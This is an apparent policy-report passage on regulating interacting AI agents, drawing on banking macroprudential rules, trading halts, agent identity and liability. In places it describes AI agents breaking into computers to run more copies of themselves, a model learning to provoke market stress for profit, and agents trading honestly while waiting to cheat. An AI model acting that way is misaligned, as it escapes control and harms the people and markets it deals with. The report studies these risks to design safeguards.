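A risk can look harmless in small tests but become serious in larger groups. In the earlier example of agents that pass on mistakes, if all agents meet, each original mistake affects about 1.7 agents in a group of 100 but about 23 in a group of 240. At 251 agents, each affected agent passes the mistake to one more on average (250 contacts × 0.4%), and beyond that size a single mistake can spread through much of the group. Epidemiologists call this pattern threshold density. *Environmental Determinants of Infectious Disease*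 cites it as a well-known example of why effects on a population are not the sum of effects on individuals.

Crawley and Tanaka found a similar threshold in their model of agents that break into computers to run more agents. In their illustration, the critical size is about 463, and a group of 16 shrinks. Their formula gives what a tester would see at each group size.

| Agents | Chance that a joint break-in succeeds | Expected change per period | Change as a share of the group |
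|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.0% | −0.8 | −5.0% |
| 64 | 14.3% | −1.8 | −2.9% |
| 256 | 18.3% | −2.1 | −0.8% |
| 1,024 | 22.2% | +11.2 | +1.1% |

A tester who looked only at the number of agents lost could be misled, because the expected loss per period grows until the group has about 167 agents and only then starts to shrink. The chance of success gives an earlier warning. It rises by about four percentage points each time the group quadruples in size, and the group starts to grow when the chance passes 20%. These numbers come from a toy model, but other cases also have early warning signs to measure, such as workload as a share of capacity for a team that checks reports, or the share of towns where both petrol stations have agents.

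Crawley and Tanaka recommend "population pacing", which means gradually enlarging a group of agents in a controlled environment, measuring how its abilities grow, and repeating the process for each new generation of models. They note that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a famous mathematical problem, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16. The larger group wasn't necessarily dangerous, since the tasks differ, but the comparison shows that a company may run a group more than 600 times as large as any for which it has published cybersecurity results.

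A regulator who finds that a risk is proportional should therefore record the largest size tested and what change would make the finding out of date. A finding about 16 agents could lapse at 64, and one about petrol stations could lapse when a fifth of them have adopted agents. The developer would then have to test again before going further.

### An order for using the tests

None of the works above combines the five tests, so the order below is this report's own analysis. The same-mechanism test comes before it as a quick way to choose which risks are worth simulating.

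1. Compare the agents together with the agents alone, keeping their number fixed. If the harm is the same, leave it to single-agent governance, and check whether those rules keep the harm rate low enough.
2. If the agents do more harm together, find out whether the extra harm disappears when each agent meets a standard that a tester can check on that agent alone. If it does, enforce or tighten that standard.
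3. If the extra harm remains, or if agents are likely to break the standard, look for one organisation that controls all the agents or a point they all pass through. Give that organisation a duty to manage the interaction. If there is none, the rule has to bind several organisations.
4. Use the growth of the harm to decide how urgent the rule is and when to test again.

This order leads to a rule that binds several sellers in the case of the pricing agents in 100 separate towns, even though the harm is exactly proportional. It leaves the chatbot with ill newcomers under single-agent governance, even though its harm is superlinear. The working paper's test of growth would give the opposite result in both cases.

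Regulators could reasonably start with reach instead, because it is easy to check and gives them somebody to contact. That may be right in an emergency, but rules written this way would put the 20,000 separate health chatbots under a scheme for interacting agents, which could do nothing for the chatbots' users.

The isolation test may give an unclear result, as it does for the Hugging Face incident. A regulator then has to weigh the drawbacks of a precaution against the consequences of being wrong. Keeping test agents in separate sandboxes is cheap and easy to reverse, so it makes sense even if interaction turns out to have mattered little. Forbidding competing shops to react to each other's prices could stop price cuts as well as price rises, so a regulator should want much stronger evidence before doing that.

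## How financial regulation separated firm-level from system-wide risk

Bank regulators have had to decide whether a financial system is safe when every bank in it meets its own standard. This is the full-compliance test applied to banks. Regulators now distinguish two kinds of supervision. *Microprudential* supervision aims to keep each bank from failing, mainly to protect its depositors. *Macroprudential* supervision aims to prevent financial distress on a scale that would damage the whole economy.

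### Two aims

In *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability*, Crockett (2000) compares the financial system to a portfolio of investments. A microprudential supervisor gives each investment equal and separate attention, while a macroprudential supervisor cares how the whole portfolio performs.

A supervisor who examined banks one at a time could give the same ratings to ten banks that fail independently and to ten that hold identical investments. Banks with identical investments tend to fail together, as copies of one AI model do.

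Borio (2003), in *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?*, distinguishes two kinds of bank supervisor. The microprudential supervisor bases each bank's standard on that bank's own risk. The macroprudential supervisor starts with the largest acceptable loss for the system, then sets each bank's standard by how much the bank adds to that loss.

Microprudential and macroprudential researchers also have different ideas of where risk comes from. Borio describes the first group as studying games against nature, where risk comes from chance, and the second as studying games that people and firms play with one another. By that comparison, a fault in a heating agent is a chance event, while the risk from two pricing agents comes from how they respond to each other.

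### Selling in a falling market

The standard example of the difference is a bank that sells assets when their price falls. Suppose ten banks each own $100 billion of the same bonds, paid for with $10 billion of capital and $90 billion of borrowed money. A rule requires each bank's capital to be at least 10% of its assets. If the bonds then lose 1% in value, each bank has $99 billion of bonds and $9 billion of capital, which is about 9.1% of its assets. To get back to 10%, a bank has to sell $9 billion of bonds and repay some of its debt.

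Suppose also that every $90 billion of sales pushes the price down by another 1%. If nine of the banks have other capital to spare and only one has to sell, the price falls another 0.1%, and the seller is left with about $8.9 billion of capital. If all ten have to sell, the price falls another 1%, which puts every bank below 10% again and forces another round of sales. When the sales end, the bonds have lost about 5% of their value and each bank has less than $6 billion of capital.

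The banks sold to comply with the rule. In *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation*, Brunnermeier, Crockett and colleagues (2009) call it a fallacy of composition to assume that making each bank safe makes the system safe. They note that highly regulated institutions were central to the crisis that began in 2007, so extending the same rules to more firms would not have been enough.

One proposal is to raise capital requirements in a boom and lower them in a slump. Suppose the rule in the example had required 12% during the boom. After the 1% fall, each bank would have $11 billion of capital and $99 billion of bonds, or 11.1%. If the regulator then lowered the requirement to 10%, no bank would have to sell bonds.

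A supervisor could still check this rule one bank at a time. The rule is macroprudential because of its purpose and the way the regulator chooses the number. Crockett likewise says that the two approaches differ more in their aims and their view of risk than in their instruments. He argues that the tools necessarily act on individual institutions, but that supervisors can use them to pursue a system-wide goal.

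For AI, this means that a harm may arise only when two agents interact, yet the remedy can be a duty on one company, such as a limit on how often its pricing agent may change its price.

### Systemic alone, or as part of a herd

Brunnermeier and colleagues call a bank "individually systemic" if it is so large and connected that its failure would hurt others. Smaller firms can be "systemic as part of a herd" if they move together. Adrian and Brunnermeier (2011) write in *CoVaR* that 100 institutions acting identically can be as dangerous as one large merged institution. Their example is the American savings-and-loan crisis of the late 1980s, in which no single lender threatened the system but the group did.

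Brunnermeier and colleagues would supervise individually systemic banks both for their own soundness and for the risk they pose to the wider system. Members of a herd, such as hedge funds that borrow heavily, would face some macroprudential rules but very little supervision of their own soundness. The five authors disagreed about whether small firms need individual supervision at all, but they agreed that a bank lending only to one kind of borrower in one region needs no extra macroprudential rule. Such a bank runs an obvious risk of failing, but its failure is less likely to spread because it is unlike most other banks.

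Adrian and Brunnermeier's measure, CoVaR, builds on *value at risk* (VaR), the most common measure of a single firm's risk. If a bank's weekly VaR at the 99% level is 8%, it loses more than 8% in only one week in 100. CoVaR is the VaR of the whole financial system when one bank is in a particular state, and the main measure, ΔCoVaR, is a difference:

ΔCoVaR = system's VaR when the bank is in distress − system's VaR when the bank is in its median state.

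A bank is "in distress" when its loss equals its own VaR. If the system's VaR is 4% when the bank has a median week and 10% when the bank is in distress, ΔCoVaR is 6 percentage points.

If losses follow a bell curve, ΔCoVaR at the 99% level is about 2.33 × σ × ρ, where σ is the standard deviation of the system's losses and ρ is the correlation between the bank's losses and the system's. The formula doesn't include the volatility of the bank's own losses, so a bank with stable losses can have a higher ΔCoVaR than one with volatile losses if its losses are more closely correlated with the system's. Adrian and Brunnermeier found only a weak link between a firm's VaR and its ΔCoVaR in data on large American firms from the end of 2006.

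The measure also captures risk from firms that behave alike. If a large bank splits into identical clones, each clone has the same ΔCoVaR, in percentage terms, as the original. But ΔCoVaR cannot distinguish firms that harm one another from firms that share a cause of harm. In the journal version of the paper, Adrian and Brunnermeier call it a statistical measure and advise regulators not to use it as an explicit target or as a basis for setting taxes. A similar measure for AI would show that many systems fail together, but a regulator would still need the isolation test to find out whether interaction caused the failures.

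### How the Basel rules score a global bank

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, uses a simpler method to decide which ones need extra capital. Its *Global systemically important banks* (2019) scores each bank in five equally weighted categories. For most indicators, the score is the bank's share of the total across a sample of banks, multiplied by 10,000. A bank with 2.5% of the sample's total exposures therefore scores 250 for size. The interconnectedness category covers the bank's claims on other financial institutions, its debts to them and the securities it has issued.

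The Committee works through an invented bank:

| Category | Score |
|---|---|
| Size | 250 |
| Interconnectedness | 208.3 |
| Difficulty of replacing its services | 500 (capped; 836.6 before the cap) |
| Complexity | 391.6 |
| Cross-border activity | 62.5 |
| **Average, rounded** | **283** |

A bank that scores more than 130 normally joins the list of global systemically important banks, and each further band covers 100 points. A bank with a score of 283 falls in the second band and needs extra capital equal to 1.5% of its risk-weighted assets. If its interconnectedness score rose to 450 and nothing else changed, its total would be 331 and it would need 2%, even though it had not grown. By contrast, the 45-million-user threshold in the EU's Digital Services Act depends only on the number of users.

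The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. The individual banking group must still hold the extra capital. Gandel's *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* (2026) reports that in November 2026 BNP Paribas moved up a band, from 1.5% to 2%, and the Japanese bank MUFG moved down to 1%. Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026) explains that regulators try to keep the top band, at 3.5%, empty to discourage banks from growing into it. An AI law could use similar bands, with stricter duties for ChatGPT than for a service that had only just crossed the threshold.

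Such a law would share two of the method's weaknesses. The first is that the scores are shares of a total, so they stay the same if every bank doubles its size and its dealings with the others. Each bank would hold twice as much extra capital in euros, but the required percentage wouldn't rise, even if the system had become more fragile.

The scores also don't capture the risk from groups of banks that behave alike. If the invented bank split into ten identical banks, each would score about 35, far below the cut-off for extra capital, but each would have the same ΔCoVaR as the original bank. A points system for AI companies could fail in the same way if 20,000 small firms all ran copies of one model.

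### The Flash Crash and trading halts

Some system-wide rules apply to the marketplace rather than to the firms that use it. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies plunged, leaving it almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close. It regained most of the sudden loss within about 20 minutes. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, that had taken place at prices at least 60% away from those of moments before.

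Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traced the crash to one fund company's sale of 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The company's program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and quickly traded them back and forth, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

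CME, which runs the futures exchange, disputed the emphasis on that order, noting that it was a small part of the day's trading. In 2015, American prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders, but many economists doubt that he could have caused the crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues concluded from trading records that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse.

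Regulators could act without settling the argument. The futures price had stopped falling after an automatic five-second pause in trading. Within weeks, American stock exchanges began to pause trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% in five minutes. Price bands later replaced those pauses. During most of the trading day, a separate rule now halts the whole stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%. It halted trading four times in March 2020. A halt doesn't require anyone to identify the program at fault, and it gives people time to check whether a price makes sense.

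Halts can also backfire, because traders may rush to sell before one begins. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and suspended it after four trading days, two of which had ended early when prices hit the limit. The operators of a marketplace for AI agents would have to choose its limits carefully.

### What financial authorities have said about AI

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that wider use of AI in trading could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress, making a shock worse. It also said a model could learn that it profits from market stress and act to make stress more likely. The first danger could begin as a correlated failure, in which copies of a model sell without responding to one another, and become an interaction once their sales move the price they all face.

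The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring such dangers and lacked good data. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised British regulators for waiting to see what happened and called for stress tests designed around AI.

In a stress test, the tester asks firms how they would respond to a hypothetical crisis. Detecting herding requires combining their answers, because each firm's plan to sell may be reasonable on its own but leave no buyers if the others sell too. The Bank of England had already run a system-wide exercise of this kind with about 50 financial firms, though it did not focus on AI. The authorities' statements are warnings and do not document a market crash caused by AI models acting alike.

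### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

The 2026 list included 29 banks. Banks need licences, and those in the Basel sample have to report the figures used to calculate their scores. Nobody has a comparable list of AI agents, and a regulator who doesn't know how many are active can't calculate anyone's share of the total.

The comparison works better if the bank's counterpart is the company that hosts a model. Relatively few companies host the most widely used models, and they could report how many agents they run and how many transactions those agents make with agents hosted elsewhere. Their reports would not cover open-weight models run on private computers.

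It would also be hard to find an equivalent of bank capital for AI. Capital absorbs a bank's losses whatever caused them, so a bank regulator doesn't have to predict the cause. An AI company could hold money or insurance to compensate victims, but neither would stop agents from passing on a mistake or keeping prices high. An AI regulator would have to choose precautions for particular dangers, and would need to know more about how each one arises.

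Bank rules also take effect slowly. According to the Financial Stability Board's *FSB Publishes 2025 G-SIB List* (2025), the 2025 list used data from the end of 2024 and set capital requirements that take effect in January 2027. A two-year delay may be tolerable for a bank's balance sheet, but AI agents can change their behavior much faster. Hundreds of agents at OpenAI took only hours to adopt a new method of getting data from Hugging Face.

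Financial supervisors have also had to deal with firms they couldn't easily watch. Brunnermeier and colleagues suggest supervising hedge funds through their prime brokers, the banks that lend to them and handle their trades. AI agents similarly depend on cloud providers, payment firms and marketplaces. A payment firm could limit an unidentified agent's hourly spending, even if nobody knew who had started it.

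## What multi-agent rules add and what they cost

Multi-agent rules, such as a spending limit for unidentified agents, can catch harm that tests of single agents miss. But somebody has to build and pay for the identity systems, logs and halt mechanisms that these rules depend on, and this gets harder as more organisations control the agents.

### Three tiers and four practices

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under *singular governance*, one organisation controls every agent. Under *federated governance*, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment, such as an online marketplace, and accept common terms. In *open environments*, agents meet on the public internet, where no authority can bind them all and common rules exist only if participants adopt them voluntarily.

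They then follow four practices across the tiers. *Attribution* means tracing an outcome to the agents that caused it and the people or companies behind them. *Authorisation* means ensuring each agent acts within a mandate. *Oversight* means responsible people can see what agents are doing and step in. *Evaluation* means checking, before and during use, that the system is fit for its purpose.

| Practice | One organisation | Shared framework | No common authority |
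|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Search one organisation's logs | Join several organisations' logs | The other agent may have no verifiable owner |
| Authorisation | Change or withdraw permissions directly | A deal with another company is hard to reverse | Nobody can shut down stray copies everywhere |
| Oversight | Reviewers may not keep up with the agents | Members need a shared view of the whole system | Nobody can see the whole population |
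| Evaluation | Test all the agents together | Members have to organise joint tests | The other agents are unknown and keep changing |

### One purchasing agent in each tier

Suppose a company uses one agent to buy server hardware and another to manage the stock in its own warehouse. At first, the purchasing agent orders only from that warehouse. A manager authorises $20,000, realises she meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. If the purchasing agent checked its limit only when the task began, it may still place an order for $15,000. The company can find the mistake in its own logs, cancel the order and make the agent check its limit before every purchase.

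A different mistake occurs if the stock agent, which has no authority to spend, asks the purchasing agent to buy something and the purchasing agent treats the request as approved. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" failure. The company can prevent it by having the purchasing agent confirm that a person with authority approved the purchase. It can also run the two agents together before deployment to check for the problem.

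Reid and colleagues tell a similar story about a marketplace, where a buyer's agent negotiates with a supplier's agent over several days. The manager lowers the limit during the negotiation, but the agent checked it before the change and closes the deal above the new limit. By then the supplier may have allocated stock or hired a subcontractor, so the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. A cooling-off period would have given the manager time to cancel.

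An investigator needs records from both companies to reconstruct the sale. Each company can cryptographically sign its own records, which commits it to their accuracy but doesn't prove they are accurate. The buyer also can't inspect the supplier's agent. The buyer can test its own agent against simulated suppliers, but the results depend on how well it guessed what real suppliers' agents do.

On the open internet, the purchasing agent might look for a price-comparison tool in a public directory, where other agents may have written many of the tools. Reid and colleagues cite work from the UK's AI Security Institute on servers that connect agents to outside tools. The share of these servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. If the tool favours one supplier, there may be no review board to remove it. The supplier's good reputation may also come from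 dozens of identities that one agent controls, a trick known as a *Sybil attack*.

The company can still enforce its own $10,000 limit and treat every other agent as untrusted. It can also restrict its agent to a short list of actions, though this makes the agent less useful. Testing might catch an unknown agent cheating, but it can't establish that the agent is honest, because the agent could trade honestly any number of times while waiting to cheat on a larger sale.

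### Agent identity and shared records

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes changes to an agent from changes to its surroundings. In its road safety analogy, driver training changes the driver, while traffic lights and roundabouts shape how drivers affect one another. The paper uses the term *agent infrastructure* for the equivalent of traffic lights and roundabouts for AI agents. This infrastructure can link actions to agents and their users, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm.

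One proposal is *identity binding*, which ties an agent or its actions to a legal person, much as a number plate ties a car to its registered keeper. The identity needn't be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only for purposes such as legal action.

Identity binding addresses harm that depends on anonymity, such as cheating a buyer and returning under a new name. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, according to Reid and colleagues. That is about 88 agents per owner, so a reputation system that counted each agent as a separate voice would be easy to manipulate. But identity binding would do little about the two petrol stations, because everyone already knows who owns them.

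The technical standards for agent identity are mature, but no widely trusted organisation issues the credentials. Reid and colleagues compare this gap with website security before Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues the certificates browsers use to check a site's identity. Withdrawing a credential is also difficult without a central provider. Credentials that expire quickly reduce this problem, but they work poorly for agents that run for months.

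*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace an agent through its vendor without registering every agent in advance. An investigator puts a distinctive piece of content, called a "canary", in front of an unknown agent, and the vendor then searches its records for that content. In tests on real agents, simple word-based canaries achieved near-perfect detection when nobody tried to evade them. Canaries based on meaning also survived paraphrasing. The method needs a vendor with records to search, so it wouldn't help with an open-weight model on somebody's home computer.

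### Joint tests, limits and halts

Identity and logs help an investigator after something has gone wrong. A joint test can reveal a harmful interaction earlier by running agents from several companies in one simulated environment for many rounds. The testers can also introduce faults, such as a delayed reply or a corrupted message, and see whether the system keeps them from spreading. They have to repeat each test because the same starting point can lead to different results. Companies may also be reluctant to expose proprietary agents to rivals.

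Quotas address the overuse of a shared resource. Suppose five agents fish a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit. Each agent can take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If each takes 15, only 25 tonnes remain, which grow to 50, and the agents empty the lake the following month. Reid and colleagues describe similar simulations in which language-model agents with neutral instructions usually exhausted the resource quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. A company that tells its own agent to hold back will lose out to companies that don't, so the limit has to apply to everyone.

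Access restrictions can limit contagion between agents. An agent that can contact only approved agents has fewer routes for spreading a malicious instruction, and an agent with few permissions can do less damage if an attacker takes it over.

Random delays can spread out sudden rushes. Suppose an insurer cuts its price by a dollar, and 100,000 customers' agents switch to it within an hour. The insurer raises its price to cope, so they all move to the next-cheapest company, which then raises its price too. If each agent had to wait a random number of days, up to 30, only about 3,300 would switch each day and insurers could adjust gradually. Giving every agent the same delay would only postpone the rush.

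A circuit breaker pauses activity when a measure of the whole system, such as the rate of switching, passes a threshold. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the thresholds for shared resources secret so that agents can't learn to stay just below them. Secrecy might also prevent a rush to sell before a halt, a problem that worried Chinese regulators, although a business would find it hard to challenge a rule it can't read. On the open internet, a halt may have to cover several platforms at once. No single operator could order such a halt, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it tried.

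### Market design and liability for joint harm

A broader proposal is to design the whole market in which agents meet. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do any task humans routinely do, might first appear in a network of narrower agents with complementary skills. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. For example, one agent finds a company's filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them and a fourth combines the results. Testing any one of these agents for safety would not reveal what the network can do.

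The proposed defence has four layers: market design, basic safety for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. The layers reinforce one another only if they tend to fail for different reasons, unlike the bank's five fraud agents, which shared a model.

The proposed market design starts with *insulation*. The agents would trade in an environment separate from the open internet and real financial systems, and a person would check their outputs before these affected the outside world. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) calls a fully sealed market useless, but suggests that partly separated ones may help contain failures. The purchasing agent, for example, couldn't work in a sealed market because it has to pay real money for real servers. But if a person must approve every purchase, trading can go only as fast as people can review it.

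Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their framework concerns a future large-scale network of agents, not today's. The patchwork hypothesis is also about what a network could do, and greater ability doesn't by itself mean harm will follow.

Liability raises a different problem, because harm can result from several actions that were each reasonable. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation and conclude that the participating agents are then responsible only as a group. Courts have dealt with uncertain causes before, as in *Summers v. Tice*, a Californian case from 1948. Two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, who couldn't prove whose shot had hit him. The court held both liable unless one could show that he wasn't responsible. But the owners of interacting agents, unlike the hunters, may not have been careless.

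Dividing the damages can also weaken the incentive to prevent harm. Suppose three companies' agents together cause an expected loss of $90,000 a year, and any one company could prevent it by spending $40,000. If a court splits the damages equally, each company expects to pay $30,000, so none has a reason to spend the $40,000 unless the others share the cost. If the marketplace had to pay the full $90,000, it would save $50,000 by paying for the precaution itself, but it might then charge sellers higher fees or exclude small ones.

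### What official texts contain

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) includes a companion report on managing risks from agents. One of the report's ten principles is "Multi-Agent Stability", which means resilience against failures that come from interaction, such as feedback loops and errors that spread from agent to agent. Under the guidance, agent developers should set rules for how agents delegate tasks and share context, and work out how errors could spread. Deployers should test agents together even if each has passed its own evaluation.

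The guidance lists system-wide controls, and tests across deployments that share models or tools, as "shared responsibilities", but it doesn't name one party that must organise them. These are also the least developed parts of the field. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes infrastructure for detecting and remedying agents' harmful behaviour as less mature.

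Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, warns that coordination among agents can have unpredictable outcomes and cascading effects. That month, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the American standards agency NIST, asked the public for information about the security of AI agents. Casper and Mindermann report that the request treats multi-agent threats as a distinct area of risk, and that planned NIST reports will do the same. The request creates no duties, though. A Chinese standards committee has published research that lists the spread of hallucinations, deadlock between agents and overloaded resources as threats.

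The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice deals with interaction between agents indirectly. Signatories that provide the most capable models must assess four specified systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. The Code names collusion, miscoordination and interaction with other AI systems as sources of risk, but doesn't include harm from interacting agents among the four. A provider therefore has to consider collusion when it assesses how its model could cause, for example, loss of control. Providers must also look for other systemic risks, but they largely decide for themselves whether harm from interaction is one.

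None of these texts requires a marketplace to test its sellers' agents together. Some companies already limit how agents interact within their own products, where a single company controls the environment. Anthropic's service for managed agents caps how many can run at once in a session and how far they can delegate tasks. Tencent Cloud runs each agent on a separate operating-system kernel so that a failure in one doesn't spread to others on the same machine.

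### The case against separate rules

In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), the judge Frank Easterbrook made a classic argument against writing special law for a new technology. Many court cases involve horses, because people sell them, race them and get kicked by them. But he argued that a lawyer understands these cases better by studying contract, property and injury law than by studying a "law of the horse". A sceptic can make the same argument about a law of interacting agents.

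General law already covers many dealings between AI agents. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. Agency law, which governs people who act for others, suggests an answer to the dispute over the servers. A business is generally bound by a representative who appeared to have authority, so if the supplier had reasonably relied on the original $20,000 limit, the buyer would probably have to honour the deal. A court could reach that result by analogy, without any rule about AI.

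Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, two American law professors, make a broader version of this argument in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Many legal rules require intentions, which AI programs don't have. Ayres and Balkin propose judging the programs' conduct by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and holding responsible the people and companies that design and use them. On this view, a company can't escape liability by delegating a task to software.

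In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say the main responsibility for preventing AI accidents lies with developers and deployers. They expect market incentives to be enough in many cases and regulation to fill the gaps, much as with earlier technologies. Their essay supports the presumption that a regulator should show where ordinary responsibility fails before creating a new system of rules, though it isn't about multi-agent rules.

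That is hard to show, because evidence from deployment is thin. In mid-2026, organisations seldom designed their agents to work together, and much of the research comes from simulations. Reid and colleagues themselves write that real-world data on agent failures are scarce. Public databases mostly record incidents that became news, while companies keep the smaller ones to themselves. A regulator who wrote detailed rules now might prevent failures that happen only in simulations and miss those that happen in practice.

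Single agents also remain unreliable, and their errors often spread to other agents. Reid and colleagues describe a study of a three-stage system in which one agent planned, another carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. Spending on a better planner would therefore have reduced the multi-agent failures too.

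Duplicated duties can even make a system less safe. Suppose one careful reviewer catches 80% of faults. Two such reviewers working independently would miss only 4%. But if each relies on the other and catches only half, they miss 25%, more than the 20% that one careful reviewer would miss. A regulator could cause this problem by making the deployer, the marketplace and the model provider all responsible for monitoring, and the three could blame each other after an accident.

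Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, replied to Easterbrook in 1999 that software regulates what people can do online, and that lawmakers can influence how it is built. His reply also applies to agents. A court can decide who pays for the servers, but it can't add a cooling-off period to a marketplace before the sale. General law also works best when an injured person knows whom to sue and can point to a breach of duty. The drivers who overpay because two pricing agents respond to each other may not know whom to sue or be able to identify a breach.

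Agency law has limits here too. Noam Kolt, a legal scholar, argues in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that the usual ways of controlling human agents (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) may not work for AI agents, which act very quickly and make decisions people can't interpret. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay, *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), also weakens the case for relying on tests of single models. They argue that a model's safety depends largely on the context where people use it, and other agents are part of that context.

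The thin evidence is a better argument against detailed mandates than against collecting data. Interaction failures happen outside simulations, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. A smaller failure occurred in AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents share a group chat and files. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with the list's name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four agents searched for it over four days while people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. A company might record such a failure as wasted computing time and never learn that interaction had caused it. A duty to keep joint logs and report incidents would help a regulator find out how common these failures are.

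Improving individual agents would reduce some interaction failures but not all. A planner that made fewer mistakes would pass fewer on, but two cars that followed incompatible driving rules more faithfully would block the ambulance more often. The objection about duplicated duties is harder to answer, and it can be raised against the "shared responsibilities" in the companion report. A regulator can reduce the problem by giving each task to one named party. For example, the marketplace could run joint tests, while each seller kept its own agent's permissions up to date.

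### Two errors of classification

Suppose a regulator applies single-agent rules to an interaction risk. In the example of the 100 towns with two petrol stations each, it requires an annual test of all 200 pricing agents, at $5,000 per agent. Every agent passes, because none overcharges when its rival has no agent. The stations spend $1 million a year on tests, and drivers still overpay by $100,000 a week, or $5.2 million a year. The regulator may also conclude from the test results that it has dealt with the problem.

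The opposite error is to write multi-agent rules for a proportional risk. Suppose the 20,000 firms with health chatbots each have to spend $10,000 a year on agent identity and a shared log. Together they spend $200 million a year, but about 10,000 people a year still get dangerous advice, because the harm doesn't come from chatbots affecting one another. The firms also have less money to test the advice, and the shared log creates a privacy risk by collecting people's medical conversations in one place.

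A regulator who is unsure what causes the overcharge can compare a rule's cost with its expected savings. Suppose a limit on how often petrol stations may change their prices would cost $1.3 million a year, including the price cuts that drivers would miss. If the agents' responses to each other cause the overcharge, the limit would end it and save drivers $5.2 million a year. Otherwise, it would save nothing. The limit is worth its cost if the regulator thinks interaction is more than 25% likely to be the cause. If the limit would remove only half the overcharge, the likelihood must be above 50%.

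The two errors also differ in who notices them. A firm that pays $10,000 a year for a useless log has good reason to complain, but a driver who pays two cents more per litre probably doesn't know it. A missed interaction risk can therefore last a long time. Unnecessary rules can last too, if the companies that sell identity and logging services lobby to keep them.

Waiting for certainty also has risks. Reid and colleagues warn that core infrastructure will become expensive or impossible to add once large numbers of agents are active. But it doesn't all have to be added at once. Chan and colleagues point out that agent identities are useful only if others recognise them, while tools that let people intervene in an agent's actions or undo them help immediately, even if few organisations adopt them. A regulator could require those tools first for agents that spend money, since they would limit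 the damage from a faulty purchasing agent whether the fault began in that agent or in another. It could trial more expensive measures, such as shared logs, in one marketplace with a fixed end date, and renew them only if they revealed harm that the sellers' own records had missed.
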